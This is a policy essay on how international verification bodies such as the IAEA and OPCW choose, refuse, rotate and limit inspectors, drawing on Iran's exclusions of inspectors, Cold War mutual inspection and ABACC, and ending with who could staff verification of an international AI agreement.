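The IAEA's Director General proposes inspectors to each state by name and gives their qualifications, nationality and grade. The OPCW sends all its members a single list of inspectors with similar details. The table compares the IAEA model agreement of 1972 with Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| | IAEA model agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
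|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 30 days | 30 days after the state acknowledges the list |
| If the state does not answer | No designation, because the state must consent | The inspector counts as accepted |
| Objecting later | At any time; the Director General withdraws the designation | At any time, but the objection takes effect after 30 days |
| Objecting once the body has announced an inspection | No rule against it | The state may not seek to remove anyone on that team |
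| Reasons | None required | Optional |
| Remedy | The Agency proposes others; the Director General can take repeated refusals that impede inspections to the Board | The secretariat proposes others; the Director-General must take refusals that hamper its work to the Executive Council |

A state can delay the designation of an IAEA inspector by not replying to the proposal, whereas an OPCW inspector can be designated without a reply. The difference is smaller in states that apply the IAEA's Additional Protocol, under which an inspector counts as designated unless the state objects within three months.

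The IAEA and the OPCW both name the team when they announce an inspection, and the IAEA may give as little as 24 hours' notice. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state could still object to someone named in the notice, such as an enrichment expert. An OPCW member must have objected at least 30 days before the notice.

The right to refuse inspectors is almost as old as nuclear inspection. IAEA rules from the early 1960s already let a state object at any time. The Director General then had to propose someone else, and could take repeated refusals to the Board. Neither agreement in the table sets a penalty for refusing. The IAEA's Board can call on the state to act, and can report it to the UN Security Council if the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The Board would struggle to justify such a report over a few refused inspectors if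 many others were available. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them. Both agreements therefore protect the number of inspectors more than their quality.

A hypothetical example shows how much inspectors' expertise can matter. Suppose a specialist has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a disguised change to an enrichment plant, a newcomer has a 20 per cent chance, and each looks independently. A team of two specialists and two newcomers would miss the change about 10 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the state refuses both specialists and the Agency replaces them with newcomers, the team would miss it about 41 per cent of the time.

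### Nationals of the accuser and the accused

Some treaties exclude certain inspectors by nationality. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of a site where it suspects another member of cheating, but no national of either state may join the team. The OPCW picks the team from inspectors specially designated for such inspections. Members can refuse people on that list in the usual way, but they have to do so before they know that anyone will accuse them.

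The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the same ban for its on-site inspections. Nobody has applied it to a real accusation, because the treaty has not entered into force. Several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. The ban could matter more under this treaty than at the OPCW, because member states can nominate inspectors from their own institutions, and many of them would return to their jobs after an inspection.

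Neither the IAEA's model agreement nor the OPCW's general rules for routine inspections bar any nationality. A state can still refuse an inspector because of nationality, since both bodies tell the state each inspector's nationality and neither requires it to give a reason for refusing.

Excluding both sides' nationals protects the finding from the most obvious charge of bias and spares inspectors from having to accuse or clear their own country. The rule also suggests that the drafters did not expect an oath to reassure everyone, since all OPCW inspectors have sworn to ignore their governments. But the rule is crude, because it excludes only the two countries' own nationals and not those of their allies. If the United States accused Russia, British or Belarusian inspectors could still serve. The team would also lose people who know the inspected country's language and industry.

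Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state may send an observer to the inspection, and the inspected state should normally accept that person. If it refuses, the inspectors record the refusal in their report. The test-ban treaty has a similar arrangement.

### Iran and the IAEA's inspectors

On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew the designations of several IAEA inspectors with long experience of its enrichment plants. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, said this removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, issued that day, Grossi (2023) accepted that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the step but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran had already refused 38 inspectors in January 2007, soon after the Security Council imposed sanctions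 on it, but the 2023 withdrawals removed people who were doing essential work at the plants.

Iran's foreign ministry described the move as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Iran did not claim that these inspectors had done anything wrong. *US, E3 misused IAEA to achieve own political objectives* (2023), published by the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that the ministry's spokesman, Nasser Kan'ani, accused the four governments of misusing the Agency for their own ends. Press reports at the time said that the excluded inspectors were mainly French and German. If so, Iran punished sworn international staff for the policies of governments whose instructions they had promised not to take.

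The remedies in the agreement achieved little. In November 2023 Grossi was still calling the exclusions a "very serious blow" to the Agency's work (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work*, 2023). The Board waited until 5 June 2024, almost nine months after the withdrawals, to pass a resolution calling on Iran to reverse them (IAEA, 2024). That November Iran offered to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors, which would have partly repaired the damage but left Iran in control of who came.

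A second dispute did concern the inspectors' conduct. On 14 May 2025 two inspectors visited Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and took some pages of its design questionnaire back to Vienna instead of leaving them in the Agency's office at the site. The Agency returned the pages on 26 May and said that it regretted the oversight. In August Iran objected to the two inspectors' continued designation. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Agency replied that the pages described part of the interior but contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Carrying papers out of a secret site is a serious lapse even when the papers are harmless, but an honest mistake that the Agency itself reported is weak grounds for losing two experienced inspectors.

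On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel began bombing the next day. Iranian officials said that the Agency had given Israel a justification for the attack, according to Iran Daily's *Iran confirms IAEA inspections of nuclear sites last week*. Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents, whose authenticity remains unproven, and claimed that the Agency had passed the names of Iranian nuclear scientists to Israel. *Kayhan*, a hardline newspaper, called for Grossi's execution as an Israeli spy. The timing of the Board's vote does not show that the inspectors spied, because the Board's 35 member governments decide how to vote.

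The war shifted the dispute from particular inspectors to inspections themselves. The Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In talks that August, Iran proposed that the Agency request inspections of undamaged sites case by case. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had spared, Grossi told the Board (IAEA 2025). The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement. Araghchi complained that the resolution had disrupted cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

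The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June, but of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran had declared, the IAEA could inspect none outside Bushehr. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi reported that the Agency could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was. Before the 2025 attacks, the Agency had estimated the stock at 9,875 kilograms, including 441 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

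Diplomacy that summer did not restore access. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war in mid-June. Grossi understood the deal to include access for his inspectors, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant it, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and inspectors again saw only Bushehr, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi told the Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

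In November Iran was still refusing access to the damaged sites, telling the Agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States publicly threatened to attack its nuclear facilities again. Inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, and they do not know exactly where it is, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. Later that month, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the Agency must condemn the strikes before it could demand access, according to JNS's *Iran*.

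Different staff would not have removed Iran's main objection. Even perfectly loyal inspectors report to a Board on which the United States sits, and a report that located Iran's uranium precisely could help an air force find it. After what happened with UNSCOM, a government could reasonably worry about this. But if Iran keeps everyone out, its enemies have no reason to believe that the uranium is where it should be. If inspectors do return, the earlier refusals mean they will have to work out what happened to the stockpile without some of the people who knew the plants best.

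### Letting the parties check each other

Designation and nationality bans are both meant to keep people who would act out of national loyalty off the inspection team. Such loyalty does less harm under mutual inspection, because each side's inspectors balance the other's.

The United States and the Soviet Union used this method for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah. The Americans had to check the vehicles because the Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked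 much like that of a banned one.

Washington and Moscow gave each other lists of their inspectors in advance, and each could object to names on the other's list. Each had less reason than Iran to abuse this right, because the other could respond by refusing inspectors in turn. Neither had to be sure that the inspectors were impartial, because Washington believed the Americans at Votkinsk, who worked for it, and Moscow could form its own view from its inspectors in Utah.

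New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides carried out 328 in total before the Covid-19 pandemic stopped travel in March 2020. The United States wanted to resume inspections in August 2022, but Russia refused, arguing that Western visa and flight restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American sites. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Reciprocity had encouraged both sides to admit inspectors, but it also meant that inspections could stop for both once one side believed it was getting less than it gave.

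Mutual inspection also produces no finding that outsiders have to accept. When the United States accused Russia of building a missile that broke the INF Treaty, Russia denied it. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so neither side could use them to check. Even if American inspectors had found the missile, a third country would have had to decide whether to believe them.

### Argentina and Brazil

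Argentina and Brazil combined mutual inspection with a permanent organisation. Both had built enrichment plants that the IAEA did not inspect, and each worried that the other might want a bomb. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Its inspectors are specialists from the two countries, and each inspects sites in the other country. Most of them normally work for national nuclear institutions and serve ABACC when called on.

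Argentina and Brazil have equal numbers of members on ABACC's governing commission, and the posts of secretary and deputy secretary alternate between them. An Argentine inspector may still want to please his employer in Buenos Aires, but that employer normally wants to find out what Brazil is doing. A seconded official's temptation to excuse his own country does much less harm if he never inspects it.

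Secondment lets a small full-time staff draw on people who work with reactors and enrichment every day, without requiring them to give up their careers. But an inspector may come from an institution that could use what he learns. Brazil guards the design of its centrifuges so closely that in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over panels that hid them from inspectors.

ABACC would not reassure the rest of the world on its own, because two friendly neighbours could agree to overlook each other's secrets. Under a second 1991 agreement, the IAEA also inspects in both countries. It works and shares equipment with ABACC but must reach its own conclusions. ABACC's success is therefore evidence for mutual inspection between two countries, but weaker evidence that it could work without an outside body.

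### What the treaty record shows

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden has a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015, which gives a rough idea of how common each arrangement has been. Two teams used it in April 2026 to describe 99 verification mechanisms, meaning separate systems for checking compliance. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, classifies them by who did the inspecting. The numbers for multilateral mechanisms in this table are calculated from its percentages.

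| Who inspects | Between two parties (61 mechanisms) | Among several parties (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties' own inspectors | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

Of the 18 multilateral mechanisms with an institution, 10 had one created by the treaty and 8 used an existing one. Institutions ran only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but they ran 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, in which one party challenged another's compliance. If no mechanism is counted twice, about 43 per cent of the institutions' mechanisms dealt with challenges, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Chennery and colleagues take this to suggest that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries.

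That reading is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Both analyses came from a two-day research sprint, and they give different totals for the number of agreements, 31 and 33. The 99 mechanisms are not independent cases, since each agreement has about three on average. A few treaties between Washington and Moscow probably account for many of the bilateral mechanisms. The database also appears to record what agreements provide for, which can differ from what states do. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, but no member has ever requested one.

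The multilateral figures favour institutions less than they may first appear to, since slightly more than half of those mechanisms still used the parties' own inspectors. Some agreements avoid the usual difficulties. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets its consultative parties send their own nationals to any station at any time, and the host has no right to refuse them. States can tolerate this because they keep few military secrets there. The 1990 treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe had 22 original members, but they belonged to two alliances, so in practice the inspections resembled those between two parties.

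### Why numbers matter, and whether mixed teams help

If every party to an agreement had to inspect every other, n parties would need n × (n − 1) inspection relationships. Ten parties would need 90, and the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 37,056. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar point about coordination and add that rivals find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

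In practice, most of those relationships would go unused because few members have inspectors to send. Members without inspectors might receive contradictory reports. A factory could also have to admit several teams in succession, each able to pass the factory's secrets to a different government.

The threat of retaliation is also weaker when two states are not equally interested in inspecting each other. When the United States and Russia inspected each other, each had something the other badly wanted to see. But a small country with no chemical industry cannot punish a large one for refusing its inspectors, because the large one has little interest in inspecting it.

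A mixed team could reduce the number of visits while still giving the rival parties their own witnesses. The 1953 Korean armistice set up a version of this. The United Nations side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. These four countries supplied officers to check that neither side was bringing in extra forces. Each inspection team had equal numbers from the two pairs of countries. The officers often disagreed about what to inspect and what they had found, and because the teams were evenly split, nobody could settle the disagreements. In 1956 the United Nations Command ended the teams' work in the South, accusing the other side of breaking the armistice.

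An odd number of countries avoids a tie but shifts the argument to the country with the deciding vote. From 1954 India, Canada and Poland supervised the ceasefire in Vietnam, with India in the chair. In 1962 India and Canada reported that North Vietnam was supporting attacks on the South, and Poland dissented. The commission could issue a report despite the dissent, but the result depended heavily on how the Indian government instructed its delegates.

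The inspected state's right to refuse inspectors gives it more power when a team mixes sworn international staff with seconded national officials. If nine inspectors decide by majority and split five to four, a state that can remove one of the five can change the outcome, unless the replacement agrees with the person who left. Requiring unanimity would be worse, because the member most sympathetic to the inspected state could then block any finding. A mixed team therefore works better if its national members do not decide the result. They could watch the measurements, take a share of each sample and attach a written objection to the report, while sworn staff sent by neither side drew the conclusions.

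## Service limits, rotation and cooling-off periods

Even sworn staff whom neither side sent had employers before they joined, and most will have others after they leave. A verification body has several rules for managing the resulting conflicts of interest. A service limit caps how many years a person may work for the body, and rotation moves staff between countries, sites or files. A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for the body and working for an employer with a stake in its findings. It can apply before someone joins or after they leave.

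| Rule | Conflict it addresses | What it does not touch |
|---|---|---|
| Service limit | A few people, or the nationals of a few countries, hold the important posts for decades | Hope of a job with an interested employer, which it may strengthen |
| Rotation | An inspector grows friendly with the managers of a plant, or defends his own earlier findings about it | Loyalty to a government |
| Cooling-off period before joining | A recruit still sympathises with a former employer or has to judge his own past work | Hope of returning there |
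| Cooling-off period after leaving | An employer rewards a helpful inspector with a job | Rewards other than jobs |

Rotation loses less expertise than a service limit because the inspector stays with the body. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally moves them after at most seven years so that they do not get too close to the operator. They keep their training, but each successor has to learn the plant. An international body can rotate inspectors between countries in the same way, but it should move only a few at a time. If the IAEA had taken all its experienced inspectors off Iran's enrichment plants in one year, it would have lost much of the knowledge it lost when Iran excluded them in 2023.

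### The OPCW's seven-year limit

In July 1999, two years after the OPCW began work, its Conference made it a "non-career organisation" whose staff may normally serve no more than seven years in total. The limit covers nearly all professional staff, including inspectors. Language staff are exempt, and so are General Service staff, who mostly do clerical and support work. A 2026 advertisement for the OPCW's *Legal Adviser (Director) (D-2)* still states the limit, so it applies to senior posts too.

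Many of the OPCW's founding staff had joined at about the same time, so a strict limit would have made them leave together. Under the OPCW's 2003 decision on tenure, an average of one-seventh of the staff covered by the limit would instead leave each year. The Director-General could keep people beyond the limit until the start of 2009. At that point, no more than a tenth of the staff who had been there in July 1999 could remain, and by the end of 2009 everyone who had served more than seven years had to leave, apart from the exempt groups.

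Inspectors can serve for up to seven years, but they are not guaranteed the full term. The OPCW's *Recruitment Information* specifies a first contract of two years for professionals, the 2026 advertisement specifies three, and the Director-General may decline to renew either. An inspector needs at least one renewal to serve all seven years, and each renewal gives a government that dislikes him an opportunity to lobby against him. A single seven-year contract would keep the same limit without creating that opportunity, but it would make a mediocre inspector harder to remove.

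### A decade of exceptions

The OPCW was due to finish applying the limit to its founding staff by the end of 2009, but it began making new exceptions in 2014, when the Conference let the Director-General rehire former inspectors. The Conference renewed the permission in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019) describes this as an "exceptional and interim measure", for use only when no other qualified candidate with relevant experience is available, even through promotion. The later decisions repeat the phrase, but the measure looks close to permanent after five approvals in ten years.

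In autumn 2023 the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama led talks on loosening the limit for other staff. Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023) told the Conference in *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy to the Twenty-Eighth Session* that the vast majority of delegations supported modest changes. Delegations could agree on extending a few contracts but not on rehiring former staff after a long break, because some feared that this would further disadvantage under-represented regions. That concern was reasonable, because applicants from countries without past staff cannot have the experience that a former employee has. Rehiring therefore tends to favour countries that have already held posts.

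The Conference therefore approved only extensions that November. New Zealand and Mexico revived the proposal to allow rehiring a year later, and the Executive Council accepted it in March 2025 with a cap on numbers and an annual report on the effects. The table compares the exceptions now in force.

| | Rehired inspectors | Extensions | Other rehired staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current terms | November 2024 | November 2023 | March 2025 |
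| Maximum at any time | 20% of authorised inspector posts | 10 posts | 20 posts |
| Break in service | Required, but of no fixed length | None | Normally three years |
| Extra service | Up to three years, once | One year at a time, up to three | Up to seven years, once |
| Review | 2026 | After three years | 2027 |

The OPCW's 2023 decision allows extensions only in exceptional cases, when a particular function or project needs continuity and the staff member has shown excellent conduct and performance. This keeps useful people, but on the contracts that give staff the least independence. Someone in their ninth year depends every twelve months on the goodwill of a Director-General who has to maintain good relations with governments.

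The three-year break in the OPCW's March 2025 decision is meant to prevent staff from making a career there, which is a different purpose from that of a cooling-off period. Without the break, a chemist could finish seven years of service and immediately start seven more. Instead, she has to build a working life elsewhere. The decision also lets her return only once, "to ensure that the OPCW remains a non-career organisation".

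The rule does not restrict what the chemist does during those three years, as a rule against conflicts of interest would. She may work for her country's defence ministry or a chemical company the OPCW inspects, and return directly from that job. The break can therefore create a conflict that continuous service would have avoided. The Director-General may also waive the rule when operational needs require more candidates, whether or not a candidate has a conflict.

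### The IAEA's version

The IAEA's *Professional staff*, a page for applicants, describes a policy of "rotation out of the organization", which limits how long staff can serve. A first contract typically lasts three years, and staff can normally serve no more than seven in total. A vacancy notice for the Agency's safeguards department, reposted by the job site Impactpool, also mentions "annual rotation exercises", which probably move staff between jobs inside the department.

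The IAEA can keep people longer because its service limit applies only "normally". It is stricter with type A cost-free experts, whose earlier service at the Agency counts towards their seven years. In the 2023 talks, OPCW delegates cited the IAEA and the test-ban treaty's organisation as useful comparisons, and the resulting decision noted that similar non-career bodies applied their limits more flexibly.

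The IAEA's reasons for its policy are that new people bring fresh knowledge and that member states benefit when their nationals come home with expertise. *職員* ("Staff"), a page in the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's pocket guide to the IAEA, gives the same reasons.

Former inspectors can help their countries keep better accounts of nuclear material and prepare for inspections. But they also know how the Agency chooses what to check and what its inspectors tend to overlook, which would help a country that wanted to cheat. They must keep confidential details secret, but they still know how inspectors think. Critics of secondment worry about officials who take such knowledge home, but under the IAEA's policy most sworn professionals eventually do so too.

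### How much experience a limit removes

The longer the work takes to learn, the more a service limit reduces the share of trained staff. If a body with 140 inspectors recruits at a steady rate and everyone serves the full limit of T years, their lengths of service are spread evenly between zero and T. Then 140/T inspectors leave each year, and the average experience of those serving is T/2. If training takes t years, the share who have completed it is 1 − t/T.

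The next table applies these formulas, assuming that an inspector needs one year to become useful and three years to be ready to lead a team. It includes a 28-year career for comparison. The share of inspectors in their last year is 1/T.

| Limit (T) | Departures a year | Average experience | Past one year | Past three years | In their last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 70 | 1 year | 50% | 0% | 50% |
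| 4 years | 35 | 2 years | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 years | 20 | 3.5 years | 86% | 57% | 14% |
| 10 years | 14 | 5 years | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| 28 years | 5 | 14 years | 96% | 89% | 4% |

A seven-year limit does little harm to skills that take a year to learn. Raising it to ten years would increase the trained share of staff only from 86 to 90 per cent, but the share able to lead a team would rise from 57 to 70 per cent. A two-year limit, the longest first term of any IAEA cost-free expert, would leave half the staff in training and nobody ready to lead a team.

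New IAEA inspectors take a structured six-month course, according to a reposted advertisement for the post of *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*. If they needed no other preparation, 93 per cent of inspectors would be trained at any given time under a seven-year service limit, and 75 per cent under a two-year limit. But some knowledge comes only from experience, such as what a particular plant looked like before its owner rebuilt it.

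The formulas underestimate turnover because they leave out early departures. If inspectors stayed five years on average, 28 would leave each year instead of 20. The formulas also apply only when recruitment is steady. A body that hires most of its staff in one year will lose many of them together when they reach the service limit, unless it spreads out their departures as the OPCW did after 2003.

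### Evidence of lost expertise

The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) warned that 21 inspection team leaders would reach their service limit in 2023, and projected a shortage of experienced inspectors that year and the next. Too few junior colleagues had enough experience to be promoted in their place, because the Covid-19 pandemic had cut the number of inspections for three years.

According to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors reached the limit in 2023, including 21 team leaders. In the imaginary body of 140, that would be a quarter of the staff in one year instead of a seventh. The pandemic was part of the cause, but the limit made its effects worse. A recruit in a career service who loses three years of fieldwork can catch up later, but an OPCW inspector can serve only seven years and has little time left to do so.

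These numbers count departures but don't measure whether inspections got worse. The assessments behind them also came from the OPCW's own secretariat, which wanted permission to rehire former inspectors. Still, the departures were documented, and the members accepted the need to rehire.

Concern had been milder a few years earlier. Van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi (2017) studied the OPCW at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, with a grant from the OPCW's secretariat. In *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead*, they wrote that the constant turnover of experts made it hard to keep up with a fast-changing chemical industry, but that worries about this had "not been vocal".

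Some skills are now harder to replace because the work that taught them has ended. The OPCW's members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in July 2023, so a new inspector can no longer learn about chemical munitions by watching a state destroy thousands of them. Inspectors also can't learn from real challenge inspections, because no member has ever requested one. According to the OPCW's July 2025 note on readiness, the organisation assigns inspectorate staff to plan training and exercises for such missions. Under the seven-year limit, these staff could leave before any member requests a challenge inspection.

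Service limits can also interrupt an investigation. Both dissenters in the Douma dispute were rehired inspectors, according to the OPCW's inquiry into the leak. Brendan Whelan returned in September 2015 and left in August 2018, which fits the three-year maximum for rehired inspectors. The fact-finding mission did most of its analysis after he left. If he had stayed, he may or may not have accepted the final report, but he could have argued about it with colleagues who were allowed to hear his objections.

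### Who gains from turnover

The strongest reason for a limit is that an official who stays for decades can become very hard to challenge. If he alone understands a country's file, his colleagues may have to take his word for it, and a government that has won his sympathy keeps a sympathetic official in the body until he retires. A limit ends both problems without anyone having to prove misconduct. If a government recruits an official as an informer on his first day, a seven-year limit means he can report to it for at most seven years, instead of perhaps thirty.

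Turnover also gives more countries a chance at a post. With 140 inspectors, a seven-year limit opens 20 posts a year, compared with five in a service where people stay for 28 years. States that joined late or trained their first specialists recently would otherwise wait a long time. Recruiting from more countries helps verification, because a government may more readily accept a finding from a staff that includes its own nationals.

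The limit creates vacancies but does not determine who fills them. The OPCW's *Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2010) lists 326 professional staff from about 75 countries, at a time when the organisation had 188 members. Western Europe and its associated states, which include the United States, supplied 128 of the staff, Africa 36 and Latin America 21. By then the OPCW had been recruiting for thirteen years and had nearly finished its first full round of removing long-serving staff, but most members still had no nationals among the professional staff. More vacancies also give influential governments more appointments to lobby for.

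The main objection to service limits on grounds of independence is that they make staff think about their next employer. Under a seven-year limit, one inspector in seven is in his last year at any time, and under a two-year limit, one in two is. The threat of dismissal deters these inspectors least because their contracts are about to end anyway. Many will look to their home governments for work, and a specialist in nerve agents may have few other choices. Although these inspectors have sworn the same oath as career officials, their job prospects look more like those of seconded officials.

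Money can reduce this pressure. An OPCW vacancy notice issued through India's chemical weapons authority describes a provident fund, a savings scheme in which the organisation adds twice what the employee pays in, so that people who leave have the capital "to move on to new challenges". Someone with a year or two of savings can refuse a ministry's first offer and wait for another, but he cannot refuse every offer.

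### Jobs before and after

The OPCW's decisions on service limits and rehiring do not cover where a former inspector may work. The OPCW staff regulations of 1999 forbid serving staff from accepting pay, gifts or favours from any government without the Director-General's approval. This rule does not cover a salary that starts the day after an inspector leaves. A promise of the job made while the inspector was still serving might count as a favour, but the OPCW could act only if it learned of the promise.

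Under the International Civil Service Commission's standards of conduct, former staff across the UN system should not take improper advantage of their old positions, but the standards set no waiting period. A bulletin that the UN Secretary-General issued in December 2006 sets firmer rules for former UN procurement staff. For one year after leaving, they may not work for a supplier they dealt with during their last three years of service. For two years, they may not approach the UN on someone else's behalf about purchases they were responsible for.

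Bank supervision is a closer parallel to inspection, because examiners also visit an organisation, read its private records and write a report that can damage it. In the United States, a senior federal examiner who was responsible for a bank for at least two of his last twelve months may not work for that bank for a year after leaving. If he does, the regulator can seek a fine or bar him from the industry for up to five years. He can still use his skills at other banks. A verification body could similarly bar a former inspector from working for the operators of sites he had recently inspected.

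The European Union decides case by case whether to restrict the jobs its former officials take. Officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in their last three years and could conflict with their former institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. This approach suits a body that cannot list every risky employer in advance, but it relies on honest reporting and on managers willing to refuse a former colleague.

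Restricting which files new recruits can work on is often more practical than making them wait before they join. American federal employees should normally stay out of a matter involving an organisation they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. A verification body could similarly hire a chemist straight from a defence laboratory and keep her off inspections of her own country. A compulsory two-year gap would protect more files, but she would need an income in the meantime and her knowledge would become outdated. UNSCOM could hardly have started work in 1991 under such a rule.

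Waiting periods after service also cost money, because few people will accept a ban on the jobs they are best qualified for unless they are compensated. If the body of 140 paid every departing inspector a full year's salary, its payroll would rise by 1/T, where T is the service limit in years. That is 14 per cent under a seven-year limit and 50 per cent under a two-year one. The body could pay in instalments and stop if the person took a forbidden job, which would let it penalise violations even after the contract had ended.

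Governments are the hardest employers to cover with a cooling-off rule. A ban on joining the home government would defeat the IAEA's aim of returning expertise to its members, and would leave some weapons specialists with almost nowhere to work. It could not apply to seconded officials, who are on loan from that government.

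## Who could verify AI, and whom they work for now

Inspectors under an agreement on artificial intelligence would have companies to please as well as governments. Most of the people who best know how to train a large AI model, and so how someone might hide the training, work for the few companies whose models the agreement would restrict. Governments employ some of the rest, and others work at universities or at small organisations that test models.

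### What there would be to check

The inspectors' work would depend on what states promised. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how to check where AI chips are, whether anyone is using known chips for a large training run, and whether tests of a model are genuine. They would track the chips rather than search for secret data centres, because few firms supply the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

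The last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Job | What inspectors would do | Skill needed | Where people with that skill mostly work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and monitoring chips | Follow chips from the factory, count them and watch them with cameras | Stocktaking, customs work, tamper-resistant hardware | Chip makers, export control agencies, universities |
| Inspecting data centres | Check the power supply and the cables that join the chips | Data-centre and network engineering | Cloud and AI companies |
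| Examining training records | Compare logs with what the chips could have done, and re-run samples | Experience of training large models | A few AI companies |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Set a model tasks in areas such as hacking and biology | Machine learning, plus knowledge of the dangerous subject | AI companies, national AI institutes, universities, independent evaluators |
| Analysing intelligence | Compare declarations with satellite images and chip purchases | Image analysis, cyber security | Intelligence and cyber agencies |
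| Interviewing staff | Question engineers and assess whistleblowers' claims | Investigation, with enough technical knowledge to notice an evasive answer | Regulators and audit firms; AI companies for the technical knowledge |

Counting chips resembles what nuclear inspectors already do, and a verification body could probably teach it in months. Training records are much harder to judge. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 3.6 million are equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about that size could together carry out a large training run. An inspector who has managed such runs knows roughly how much time is lost to crashes and restarts, and can judge whether these plausibly explain the gap. An inspector without that experience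 may have to rely on the operator's explanation.

Testing models also depends heavily on the testers' judgement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results often reveal little beyond the particular settings of a test. Two inspectors who weigh the same uranium can expect the same answer, but two honest evaluators can disagree about what a model's behaviour means. This leaves evaluators more room to interpret results in the company's favour, so their ties to the company matter more.

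### How national AI institutes hire

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its careers page, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status.

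An expert on loan from the British institute might therefore be Brazilian or Japanese. If an AI agreement copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule barring inspectors who are nationals of the accusing country, that expert could still join an inspection that Britain had requested. It would work better to bar inspectors according to which government lent them rather than their nationality.

AISI's vetting requirements vary by job, and some jobs need none. Two of the levels it uses, a Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, the most demanding, usually requires ten. AISI's *Research Scientist*, a 2025 advertisement for a specialist in chemical and biological risks, restricted applicants' nationality and made continued employment conditional on Developed Vetting. The government could therefore end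 that person's job by withdrawing the clearance. An international body that wanted to borrow someone to test whether models can help with weapons would probably get one of the people with the strictest duties of secrecy.

In 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered research posts to civil servants on loan and to employees of certain other public bodies on secondment. Civil servants had to agree the terms with both departments, including their grade on return. A notice from that year gave the length of such a posting as 12 to 24 months. If AISI lent one of these people to a verification body, that person would have two government employers at home.

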